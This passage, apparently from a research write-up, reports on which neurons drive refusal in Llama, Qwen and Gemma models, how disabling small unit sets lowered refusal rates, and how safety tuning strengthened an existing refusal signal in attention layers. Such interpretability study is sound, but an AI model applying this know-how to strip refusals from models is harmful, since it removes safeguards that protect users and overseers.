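The finding may also be specific to these units. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) disabled other small sets of units in eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and refusal rates fell in all eight.

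Results also vary between models. Liu and colleagues' method reduced the logit gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Within the Qwen family, the signal's concentration depended more on the model's generation than on its size.

Before tuning, Qwen2.5-7B already had a positive gap of about 4, and tuning raised it to about 16. All the weight changes large enough to pass the researchers' threshold were in the attention layers, and none were in the 50 units that drove refusal. Tuning may therefore have sent a stronger refusal signal through units the base model already had, although many smaller weight changes could also have contributed.
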